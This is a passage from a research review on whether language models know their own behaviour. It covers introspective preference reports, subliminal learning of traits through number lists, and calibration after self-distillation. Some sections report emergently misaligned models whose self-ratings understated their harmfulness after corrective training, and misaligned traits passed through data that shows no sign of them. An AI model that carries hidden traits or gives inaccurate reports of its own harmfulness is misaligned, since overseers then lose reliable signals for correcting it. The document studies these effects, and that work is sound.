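They then gave the models new pairs of options and estimated from the choices how much weight each model gave each attribute. The estimated weights correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 and 0.50. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because Macbeth, for example, was as likely to be assigned a preference for low ceilings as for high ones. Without fine-tuning, the same models gave reports that correlated with the fine-tuned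 models' estimated weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

A single constant vector cannot produce five different numbers for each of 100 characters, but a separate vector for each character might, just as one vector per code name works for the cities. Plunkett and colleagues leave this open, noting that fine-tuning may have taught the models to report the weights as a side effect, without introspection.

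Training the models to report the assigned weights of half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also helped with 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no preferences and so relied on their own ideas of, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would buy. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

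### When the report lags behind the choices

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with five sizes of Qwen3 and found that choices can improve before reports do. If a single change drove both, they should improve together. In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the match between choices and assigned weights was 0.82 after 1,000 training steps and 0.92 after 3,000. Over the same period, the correlation between reports and choices rose from 0.25 to 0.83. The smaller models learned the choices about as well, but in the main comparison none of them learned to report the new preferences. Two of them tended to report the opposite of what they chose, which the researchers cannot explain.

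The early version of the large model may have held the information without being able to use it in a direct answer. When the model could reason in writing before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, although the researchers ran this test only once.

Whether a model can describe what it learned seems to depend on which layers were involved in learning it. Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter layer by layer and found that the accurate version relied on layers five or six places earlier in the 64-layer network than the inaccurate one did. They suggest that a preference has to be available early enough for the later layers to put it into words. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14-billion-parameter model, which had previously failed to report its preferences. Its reports became markedly more accurate, even though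 they had not trained it to report anything. Wang and colleagues found something similar with the coded cities: a model with adapters in all layers had almost no ability to name the city, but a model with an adapter in one suitable layer could name it.

Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that made equally good choices but reported inaccurately. For each model, they scored how much each part of a small adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean identical. The researchers also kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. The similarity scores of the two groups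 overlap, so a low score does not show that a particular model's reports are wrong.

These results are evidence against the idea that training teaches the choices and the reports separately. In the accurate models, largely the same weights seem to produce both. But a stored preference could shape both kinds of answer without the model recognising the preference as its own. Lindsey requires this recognition for introspection. He also requires that the report be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, and not depend on the model's earlier outputs. He gives the example of stimulating a model to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model might answer "love" simply because that word has become more likely.

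Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that behaviour alone can never establish introspection in this strong sense, which would require evidence that one internal process monitors another. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found some evidence of a more complex mechanism for noticing planted concepts, the ability that Lindsey tested. Detection depended on several directions and could not be reduced to one. Whether a report stays accurate when the behaviour changes matters more to someone who only wants to predict the model's behaviour than whether the report counts as introspection.

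A model can also describe its behaviour correctly through a very simple association. Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to use one of 50 randomly generated labels as the first or second word of its reply. They then asked "What will my first word likely be?", or the same about the second word, and allowed only the 50 labels as answers. The model became better at answering these questions even though it had never seen them in training. They explain that the model learns to treat its answer to a prompt as the answer to questions about that prompt. For the first word, it only has to give the label it was trained to give. The second word is a slightly harder test because the model must now give the label first, but a learned link between prompt and label could be enough for that too.

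### When choices and self-descriptions come apart

If Wang and colleagues are right, a vector that makes an ordinary model take more risks should also make it describe itself as bolder. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this in four open models without fine-tuning them on risk. They built some vectors from the models' own decisions in a card game and a balloon game, where a player decides how far to pursue a reward at the risk of losing it. These vectors changed the models' choices in every test but had only weak and inconsistent effects on their answers to risk questionnaires. Vectors built from descriptions of a risk-taking person or personality shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but did not change the models' choices in any test.

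Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector of each kind, reversing one, to make a model act more riskily while describing itself as more cautious, or the other way round. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

The conflict with the earlier results may come from how narrow the vectors were. A vector from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other game, so it may have captured a habit specific to the first. Betley and colleagues' training data covered many kinds of choice, so a narrow habit would not have fit it. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on risky choices strengthens a link between behaviour and self-description that is weak in the original model. If so, fine-tuning partly produces the link, and a model's ordinary tendencies may not be linked to its self-descriptions.

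Another way to test the link is to plant a behaviour and then try to remove it. Narrow training on bad answers can make a model harmful in unrelated ways, and Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) used this effect in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, then tried to reverse the damage by training on correct answers or secure code.

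To measure harmfulness, the researchers gave each model 320 provocative prompts, sampled ten replies to each, and scored the worst of the ten. They also had the models rate themselves, for example by choosing between "harmless" and "harmful", or by answering an unrelated question in whichever of two languages had been assigned to the trait that described them. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the original models averaged 0.07 for measured harmfulness.

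| Training data and measure | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia: measured harmfulness | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia: self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code: measured harmfulness | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code: self-rated harmfulness | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Across 15 versions of the models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that asking a model about itself gives a useful signal of its safety. But the versions range from harmless originals to badly damaged models, which even imprecise self-ratings could distinguish.

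The corrective training was a harder test of the self-ratings, which were too low for trivia. The largest model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, but the average across all three models was 0.43, which implies about 0.55 for the two smaller ones. The average self-rating was only 0.14. A developer who relied on these ratings would have thought the training had worked. Some of the gap may arise because harmfulness was scored on only the worst of ten replies, while a self-rating might describe typical ones. But the scoring was the same before the corrective training, when the two measures were much closer.

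The ratings could also have risen without self-knowledge. A model that tends to pick the harmful option whenever a question offers one will rate itself as harmful, whether or not it has any information about its own replies. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have learned to describe themselves as misaligned.

### Planted behaviour and a model's own outputs

Most of these experiments trained the model to show a new behaviour, and most of those behaviours were strong and uniform. A model that always gambles, for example, can describe itself correctly with one word. None of the experiments compared a rate reported by the model, such as refusing 30% of a certain class of requests, with the measured rate. The decision weights come closest to this level of detail, but each character applied them by a fixed rule.

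The examples used to plant these behaviours also came from outside the model. They differed from what it would have written, so training on them had to change its weights, and under either reading that change produced the new self-report. Training on unaltered samples of the model's own replies does not move its weights in any particular direction on average, so the experiments with planted behaviour give no reason to expect that it would correct a wrong self-report.

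If filtering lowers a model's refusal rate from 30% to 18%, a direction shared by behaviour and self-description could lower the rate the model reports as well. But the reported rate may have been wrong before filtering, and it may not fall by the right amount. Behaviour can change well before self-description does, as it did in the large Qwen model, and one round of filtering is much milder than the training in these studies.

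Plunkett and colleagues provide the best evidence here about ordinary behaviour, because they also tested preferences they had not planted. Before the models were trained to report their preferences, their reports correlated with their choices at 0.46 and 0.40. However, this correlation could come from common sense rather than self-knowledge, since a model that assumes most people like large condos will both choose them and say that it values size. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense explains why most of their untrained models also reported preferences better than chance. Plunkett and colleagues don't compare the models' reports with another model's guesses, so guesses based on common sense might be just as accurate.

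A person could have worked out most of the planted behaviours by reading the training examples. But traits can also pass between copies of a model through data that shows no sign of them.

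## Self-distillation that passes on traits invisible in the data

Suppose a researcher uses a system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation, to tell a language model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The researcher then asks the model to continue lists of random numbers, and a filter deletes every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. A fresh copy of the same model is fine-tuned on the remaining lists, without the owl instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the new copy names the owl far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

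Alex Cloud and colleagues call this effect subliminal learning. They reported it in a 2025 preprint and then in the April 2026 *Nature* paper *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They found it when the training data was number lists, computer code or written reasoning, and the traits passed on included misaligned behaviour as well as favourite animals. The copy that writes the data is called the teacher, and the copy that trains on it is called the student. In the owl experiment, the teacher and student start with identical weights and differ only in their prompts, so the experiment is a form of self-distillation.

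The effect can be large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 number lists from a teacher prompted to love cats. With the smallest possible LoRA adapter, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. The teacher's preference is hard to detect in such lists. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, a replication by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), a simple classifier scored 0.53 at telling a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones; guessing would score 0.50.

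### The student trained on ordinary numbers

These experiments need a control student, trained on lists that the model wrote with no favourite in its prompt. Apart from the format filter, the control's training is plain self-distillation, and it is the closest thing to a direct test of how such training affects a model's traits.

In the replication, training the control student changed Qwen's answers very little. The student gave a valid answer to the favourite-animal question about 99% of the time, as the original model did. It still declined to name a favourite politician in roughly 20% to 25% of replies. It mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with 78% for a student whose teacher was prompted to favour him.

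*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compared the average change in a control student's activations with the change that each animal prompt causes in the original model. The similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction, while in students of animal-loving teachers it rose steadily during training. The control student's activations did not move far towards any of the tested traits, though they may have changed in ways this measure would miss. This agrees with the argument that training a model on its own unaltered samples does not, on average, push it in any direction.

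Neither group asked the control student to describe itself. A simple check would have been to ask Qwen, before and after training, how often it declines to name a favourite politician, and compare both answers with the measured rate. Number lists are also poor evidence of a model's habits, since they contain no refusals or arguments. Feng and colleagues trained a more realistic control on the original model's replies to 11,000 ordinary instructions, but used it only as a baseline for a letter-counting test.

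### Why teacher and student must start alike

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the first step of a student's training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core. Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and let Δ be a small change that training has made to the teacher's weights. Let J be the table of derivatives that gives the effect of each weight on each output the student has to match. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and one gradient step to close this gap moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

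Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never moves it away from the teacher. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step that made it name owls more often, then to a first approximation the student's step cannot make the student name them less often, even if the student trains only on numbers.

The theorem requires a shared starting point, a small change Δ in the teacher and a single small step by the student. The effect vanishes if the teacher's change does not affect the outputs the student matches, because JΔ is then zero. In plain self-distillation, Δ itself is zero, so there is no teacher change for the student to move towards.

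The guarantee covers only the behaviour that the teacher's training step improved. Suppose training a teacher to choose owls also made it describe itself as an owl lover. Under the theorem, the student's training step cannot reduce its tendency to choose owls, but its self-description could move in either direction. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a student's self-report will reflect the trait it acquires.

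Real training takes thousands of steps, but the theorem covers only the first. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied later steps in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits through the first ten. The student learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

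The student's update pointed slightly towards better digit reading on 78% of steps. The average cosine was only 0.0075. But when Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. Evidently, a very small component of each update can produce a large change if it keeps the same direction.

Zhang and Chen tested what happens when the teacher's outputs reveal less. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in a clothing task, then trained a student only on the teacher's outputs for digits. With a narrow network, about 41% of the confusion transferred to the student. With convolutional networks, which process images in small patches, almost none did, so a trait can fail to transfer even when the teacher and student start from the same weights.

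Traits transfer much less between language models with different starting weights. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on the same million number lists, written by a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen students named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers. The Llama students did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within the replies destroys the signal, and suggests that only a model with the same weights can link such meaningless patterns to the trait that caused them.

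### Drift along a trait direction

A system prompt changes no weights, so the theorem does not directly cover the owl experiment. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, start from the prompt instead. For each reply they define a preference gap:

G = log p(reply | owl prompt) − average log p(reply | neutral prompts)

A positive gap means that the owl prompt made this particular list of numbers more likely. A single list's gap can be positive or negative, but averaged over the teacher's own lists, G equals the average KL divergence (a measure of difference) between the teacher's outputs with the owl prompt and with the neutral prompts. This average is never negative, and it is zero only if the owl prompt doesn't change the teacher's output probabilities.

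Training on lists with a positive average gap makes the student, under its ordinary prompt, respond more as it would under the owl prompt. Liu and colleagues call this drift along a trait direction. A single list's gap predicts very little of the drift after one training step, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27 across two models and two traits. When they sorted the lists into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's drift was 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging within groups removes noise and would raise the correlation anyway, so accumulation over many steps may not explain all of the increase.

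Liu and colleagues found stronger evidence by blocking the drift. They trained a student on number lists written by a misaligned teacher, and 29.55% of the student's replies to later questions were malicious. When they penalised movement along the trait direction during training, the figure fell to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task.

Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. Resetting the student's activations along this vector to their original values removed more than half of the acquired preference. A preference for an animal did not transfer if that animal's vector could not shift the original model's preferences, as with rabbits and frogs. Feng and colleagues later transferred both preferences in the same Qwen model by using a smaller adapter and a tuned learning rate, so some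 of those failures came from the training settings.

These accounts imply that whatever distinguishes the teacher copy can pass to the student, even if the developer did not intend it. For example, if the teacher is instructed to be cautious and the instruction is deleted before the student is trained, the student might still refuse more often, even if the training data contain no refusals. Feng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to on-policy self-distillation, in which the student writes the text.

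*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a student model can pick up a judge model's trait by training only on its own outputs and the judge's scores for them. If the judge gives slightly higher scores to replies that a more owl-loving student would write slightly more often, training on those scores makes the student fonder of owls. A developer who uses a model to grade its own samples could pass a quirk of the grading prompt on to the model in this way.

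### Where the effect fails

Replications have found subliminal learning in several open-weight models, but its strength varies widely. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a larger effect in Qwen than in Gemma, and almost none in Ministral for any trait or task. Even in Qwen, students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named their teacher's animal less often than the control student did. Traits passed less well through chess moves than through numbers. They passed better through lists of one-digit numbers than through lists of three-digit numbers, which the researchers had not expected.

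Some of the apparent failures depended on how much of the network the researchers trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used one learning rate for every LoRA rank and found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all of the weights. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank and found that the lowest ranks transferred most. After full fine-tuning on 25,800 lists, the student answered "cat" only 3% of the time, but full fine-tuning on 500,000 lists transferred the preference strongly. Feng and colleagues suggest that a favourite animal is a simple change to the model, which a tightly constrained student finds instead of memorising the lists. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) likewise reports that transfer does not require LoRA when the teacher's bias comes from a steering vector.

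Nief and colleagues also trained a Qwen student on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. Under that prompt, the student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 97.9% of answers. The figure was 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt, which calls the model Qwen. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. A preference acquired this way therefore depends on the conditions, and the same self-report can be accurate in one conversation but not in another.

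More complex traits can also transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that answers in French whenever a question contains a woman's name. Its students, trained on number lists containing no names or French, partly acquired the rule.

### Whether the student knows about its trait

In the owl result, the student's answer "My favourite animal is the owl" is both the behaviour and the report of it. The student has the preference only in the sense that it gives such answers, so no separate fact could make the answer wrong. The result therefore doesn't show self-knowledge, even though the student answers a question about itself correctly.

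A student model can pick up a teacher's traits from number lists the teacher generated, but mostly only when both are copies of the same model. Privileged access would need some private channel of this kind. However, this channel transmits the difference between teacher and student, and the experiments do not show that the student also learns to describe its new behavior.

Feng and colleagues came closest to separating behaviour from self-report. Besides asking students for their favourite animal, they gave them everyday requests such as "Tell me a short story" and counted how often the teacher's favourite animal appeared. Many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in their everyday replies. The preference seems to appear in their behaviour but not in their self-reports, though "Qwen" is not an animal, and a garbled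 answer is weak evidence that a model was mistaken about its preference.

Researchers can also detect the trait without asking the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies it from the weights of the student's adapter. This shows that the information is in the network, but not that the student could use it to answer a question about itself.

No published study appears to have asked a student about its trait, as distinct from testing whether it shows the trait, or asked it where the trait came from. The French rule would make a good test because answering in French is different from saying, in English, that one answers in French. A researcher could train several students on the same teacher's lists, using adapters of different ranks. The students would answer in French at different rates, since Feng and colleagues found that students with ranks 3 to 8 acquired this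 rule best and that full fine-tuning did not pass it on at all.

Each student would then estimate how many of 100 questions containing a woman's name it would answer in French. The prompt asking for this estimate should not include a woman's name, since that might itself trigger French. If the estimates followed each student's own measured rate, the content of the lists could not explain the differences, because every student had trained on the same lists. If all the students gave similar estimates, they might be guessing or repeating what the teacher would have said about itself.

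A general tendency to produce the word "French" could still raise the estimates along with the behaviour. To check for this, the researcher should ask the same question about men's names, for which the correct answer is close to zero, and about a different AI assistant. A control student trained on the original model's lists should answer zero to all of these questions.

Asking a student where its trait came from can mislead, because a student that says "owl" to everything will also say that its teacher loved owls. A better test could use students like those in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which sometimes acquire a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. Such a student could be asked to pick its teacher's favourite colour from a list that also includes its own favourite. If it picked its own, it would probably be repeating its preference. If it consistently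 picked the teacher's, and did so more often than a control student, that would be evidence that it had learned something about where its training data came from.

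## Confidence in its own answers after self-distillation

In the owl experiments, the teacher copy differed from its student only by a line in its prompt, and the student picked up the preference that line produced. An informed teacher differs from its student by having seen the solution, so it has good reason to be certain. A student that picks up this certainty without having seen the solution will misjudge how often it is right.

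A model's stated confidence is a prediction of how often its answers are correct. If it answers a chemistry question and adds "Confidence: 0.9", it predicts that about nine in ten such answers will be correct. The model is calibrated if these predictions match its actual accuracy. The simplest measure is the overconfidence gap, which is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, but overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces this cancellation. It groups answers by stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighting each group by its number of answers.

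A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer scores a perfect zero on both measures, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong. A ranking score detects this by measuring the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received strictly higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is zero when every answer gets the same confidence.

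### A teacher that has seen the solution

On-policy self-distillation brings the student's next-token probabilities closer to the informed teacher's. The formula given earlier for the method of Zhao and colleagues puts the teacher's distribution first. Many later methods put the student's first, which gives the reverse KL divergence:

Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, reply before t) · log [ p(v | x, reply before t) / p(v | x, z, reply before t) ]

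Here x is the question, z is the extra information given only to the teacher, t indexes positions in the student's reply, and v indexes possible next tokens. The loss heavily penalizes the student for giving probability to tokens to which the teacher, given z, assigns low probability.

Suppose the confidence score comes next in the reply, and the teacher gives "1.0" a probability of 98% and "0.4" a probability of 2%. A student that splits its probability evenly between the two has a loss of 1.27 at this position. If it always writes "1.0", the loss falls to 0.02. The loss does not depend on whether the student's answer was right.

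Some methods give the teacher other information instead of the reference solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) explains that in self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the teacher sees feedback, such as an error message or a verifier's output. In the SDPO experiments described below, the teacher saw a correct solution, often one of the model's own successful attempts. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the teacher sees a demonstration.

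Students trained by a teacher that sees the solution sometimes write as if they had seen it too. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), students that had seen only the question wrote phrases like "the given solution". About 3% of tokens accounted for just over half of the total disagreement between teacher and student, so a few words can dominate the training. The teacher is also not a dependable judge of the student's reasoning. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports that seeing the solution makes the teacher better at solving problems but not reliably better at recognising errors.

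### Why the teacher's certainty is the wrong target

Three mathematical results describe the problem. In them, μ(x) is the probability that the model answers question x correctly by itself, and μ_T(x, z) is the probability that it answers correctly when it also sees z.

The student cannot learn to state μ_T(x, z) if z carries information about whether the answer will be right, because μ_T then changes with z and the student receives only x. The forecast from x alone with the smallest squared error is the average of μ_T over z, which equals μ(x), the student's own success rate.

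The second result concerns entropy, here the uncertainty about which reply the model will write:

H(reply | x, z) = H(reply | x) − I(reply; z | x)

The last term is the information that z carries about the reply. It is positive whenever z affects what the model writes, so on average the teacher's distribution is narrower than the student's. Training pushes the student towards an equally narrow distribution without giving it z, the information that justified the teacher's.

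The third result covers extra information z that a developer chose because it helps. If z raises the chance of success on some questions and lowers it on none, the average of μ_T over all questions is higher than the average of μ. A student that learned to state the teacher's average chance of success would therefore be overconfident.

The first and third results rest on different assumptions. The first assumes that the teacher receives helpful and unhelpful information in their natural proportions, so its chances of answering correctly average out to the student's. The third is closer to real training, because developers select solutions and successful attempts to give the teacher. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart the teacher's and student's accuracy can be. On 100 maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter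 reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 0.30 by itself and 0.98 with the full solution in its prompt. A confidence of 0.98 would be well calibrated for the teacher but 68 percentage points too high for the student.

However, these results don't prove that training makes calibration worse. They describe the training target, and the same training can also raise the student's accuracy. A narrower range of replies could plausibly lead to higher stated confidence, but the second result does not establish that it does.

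### Measured confidence before and after

The researchers who derived these results tested them on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used SDFT to train each model on either chemistry questions or tool use (choosing and calling the right software function), and had it state its confidence in every answer. On chemistry, Qwen's mean confidence rose from 89.7% to 97.2% while its accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 59 percentage points to 48. The table gives all the gaps.

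| Model and test | Before training | After training on the same task | After training on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 58.8 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 49.3 | 43.0 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 32.4 | 32.3 | 32.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 36.7 | 30.5 | 37.2 |

For the task a model trained on, the researchers' figures do not support their conclusion that distillation systematically worsens overconfidence. The gap narrowed in three cases and barely changed in the fourth, and ECE fell in all four. The improvement was much larger with SDPO, where Qwen's ECE on chemistry fell from 0.587 to 0.157 as its accuracy reached 81%.

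The conclusion fits the results better when the test differs from the training task. ECE rose in all four cases in that setting, although by less than 0.02 in three of them. Only Olmo on chemistry got clearly worse, from 0.492 to 0.574.

The improvement in calibration on the trained task is not good evidence of self-knowledge either. A model that gives 0.97 as its confidence on every question becomes better calibrated whenever it gets better at the task, just as a fixed report about refusals can become true because the refusal rate drifts towards it. After training, Qwen's confidence on tool use averaged 0.999, and its ranking score fell from 0.396 to 0.085. When it trained on chemistry and then tool use, the score was zero. Results elsewhere were mixed, and the ranking score rose in two of the four same-task cases.

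The cause is harder to identify because the demonstration in the SDFT teacher's prompt ended with "Confidence: 1.0". The teacher may have been copying that number as much as expressing certainty it had gained from the solution.

In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether each answer would succeed before a verifier graded it. With plain SDPO on science questions, the share of predicted successes that turned out to be failures fell from 75.3% in the first five training steps to 34.2% in the last five. This fall may not reflect growing self-knowledge, because a model that predicted success nearly every time would show almost the same fall as its answers improved. The share of all predictions that were wrong fell by a similar amount, from 70.9% to 35.2%, as it would for such a model.

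They then doubled the training weight of every attempt whose outcome the model had predicted wrongly. After training, the model failed on 23.9% of the attempts it predicted would succeed, compared with 33.3% when the extra weight went to random attempts. Average accuracy was slightly lower with the targeted weighting (64.0%) than with the random weighting (65.4%), so better answers are unlikely to explain the difference. Training used no labels for the correct predictions. The model's predictions seem to have improved because training concentrated on the attempts it had misjudged.

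### Doubt that disappears from the reasoning

Models also express uncertainty while they work, with words like "wait" and "maybe". Kim and colleagues counted how often ten such words appeared in the DeepSeek model's replies to the 100 maths problems. The average fell from 182.5 per reply without help to 8.8 with the full solution in the prompt. Most of the drop was because the replies were much shorter, at about 1,900 tokens instead of 13,000, but the words also became about a third as common per thousand tokens. When the prompt contained only the short written solution, without the reasoning that led to it, the average was 159.8.

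The researchers then made two training sets of 800 correct replies each, one written without help and one written with the solution in view. Training on the unaided replies lowered the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult maths contest, from 55% to 51%. Training on the guided replies lowered it to 20%. The guided replies, though correct, set an example of moving straight to the answer, which a model cannot safely do without the solution. They were also far shorter, so this comparison cannot show whether the larger drop came from expressing less doubt or from writing shorter replies.

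Kim and colleagues tested the effect of words expressing doubt more directly by penalising them during ordinary reinforcement learning, without an informed teacher. Replies again became shorter and scores fell, though the scores fell less than under SDPO, which had cut the AIME score by about 40%. This is fairly good evidence that suppressing expressions of doubt causes some of the harm. They also found that updating the teacher during training made the results worse, probably because the teacher then becomes more confident as the student does.

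The same training improves results in chemistry, and Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from maths to how varied the tasks are. Their chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, which also make up the test. The maths set has 14,000 varied problems, and the tests come from elsewhere. A model needs little hesitation on question types it has practised. When trained on 128 maths problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with replies up to eight times shorter, but did badly on new problems.

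Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, re-examined the method in five Qwen and Olmo models that reason at length before answering. All five became less accurate on contest maths, and Qwen3-1.7B fell the most, from 37.2% to 30.8%. The losses appeared mainly when the models were allowed long replies. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did about as well as before or better.

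A control experiment shows that the harm came from including the solution in the teacher's prompt, not from on-policy distillation itself. The same student's accuracy rose to 39.2% when the larger Qwen3-8B taught it without solutions in the prompt, but fell to 35.0% when the prompt included them. Scores for individual tokens suggest why. In one reply that reached the right answer, the student began a self-correction with the word "but", to which the teacher with the solution assigned a probability roughly 300,000 times lower than the student did.

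The trained models' writing changed much less than the teacher's had in Kim's experiment. Across the five models, checking words fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per thousand tokens and hedging words from 3.79 to 3.62. Kaur and colleagues do not claim that losing these words made the models less accurate. They suspect a wider problem, in which the model considers fewer alternatives at points where its reasoning could go several ways, and the words mark only some of those points.

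These counts measure how a model reasons, which is different from its stated confidence in an answer. A model could stop writing "wait" and still report a confidence of 0.4. But if it no longer checks its work, it has less evidence to base that number on.

### Recording the student's success instead

The first of the three results suggests a remedy. If the best possible forecast is the student's own success rate, a developer can measure that rate and train the student to state it. The study behind the SDFT measurements did this by having the student attempt each question eight times without the solution and checking the answers.

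If three of the eight attempts are right, the measured success rate is 0.375. If the student had ended its reply with "Confidence: 0.95", software replaces the 0.95 with 0.375. It does the same to any confidence score in the teacher's prompt, and distillation then continues as before. The teacher still guides the reasoning, but the confidence score now comes from the student's success rate on its unaided attempts.

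Over the eight attempts, a confidence of 0.95 is off by 0.05 on the three right answers and by 0.95 on the five wrong ones, for an average squared error of 0.565. A confidence of 0.375 reduces that error to 0.234, the lowest that any single number can achieve here. The label is still rough, because a rate of this size measured from eight attempts typically differs from the true rate by about 17 percentage points. With a single attempt, the label could only be 0 or 1, and the researchers found that models trained with four attempts or fewer stayed overconfident. They also remeasured the rate during training so that the labels would reflect the student's improvement.

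On chemistry, this lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.486 with plain SDFT to 0.266, at about the same accuracy. Qwen went from overconfident to underconfident, stating an average confidence of 0.38 while being right half the time. On tool use, mean confidence nearly matched accuracy (0.699 and 0.706) because overconfident and underconfident answers offset each other, but ECE was still 0.228. The clearest gain was in ranking, where the score rose from 0.085 to 0.555. Olmo also improved but remained overconfident, by 8 points on chemistry and 17 on tool use.

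The method also works without an answer key, by using the share of attempts that agree with the informed teacher's answer as the label. If all eight attempts give the same wrong answer and the teacher is right, the label is 0, whereas measuring agreement among the attempts alone would make it 1. With the teacher-based labels, Qwen's ECE on chemistry was 0.271, almost the same as with the answer key.

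Transfer to the other task was weaker. Qwen trained on chemistry still stated 0.954 confidence on tool use, where it was right 65% of the time. Olmo was overconfident by more than 30 points in both directions. Only Qwen trained on tool use and tested on chemistry lost its overconfidence. A model can evidently learn how often it succeeds at one kind of task while its confidence elsewhere stays almost as inflated as before. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found no study of multi-step agents that tested a distilled student's confidence in the success of a whole task on its own runs.

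### Labels from the model's hidden states

A model's internal activations, also called hidden states, may hold better information about its reliability than its words do. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, to the activations of Qwen3-14B at the point where its reasoning ends and its answer is about to begin. From an activation h, the probe computes

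p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and w and b are fitted to predict whether the answer was right. The fitting used 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test.

The researchers then sampled replies from the model, replaced every stated confidence with the probe's score, and used another model to discard replies whose wording no longer matched the number. In one reply, the model gave York instead of Glasgow as the UK's European City of Culture in 1990, with a confidence of 85. The training text kept the wrong answer and the reasoning but changed the confidence to the probe's score of 66. After fine-tuning on 10,000 such replies, the model states a confidence without the probe.

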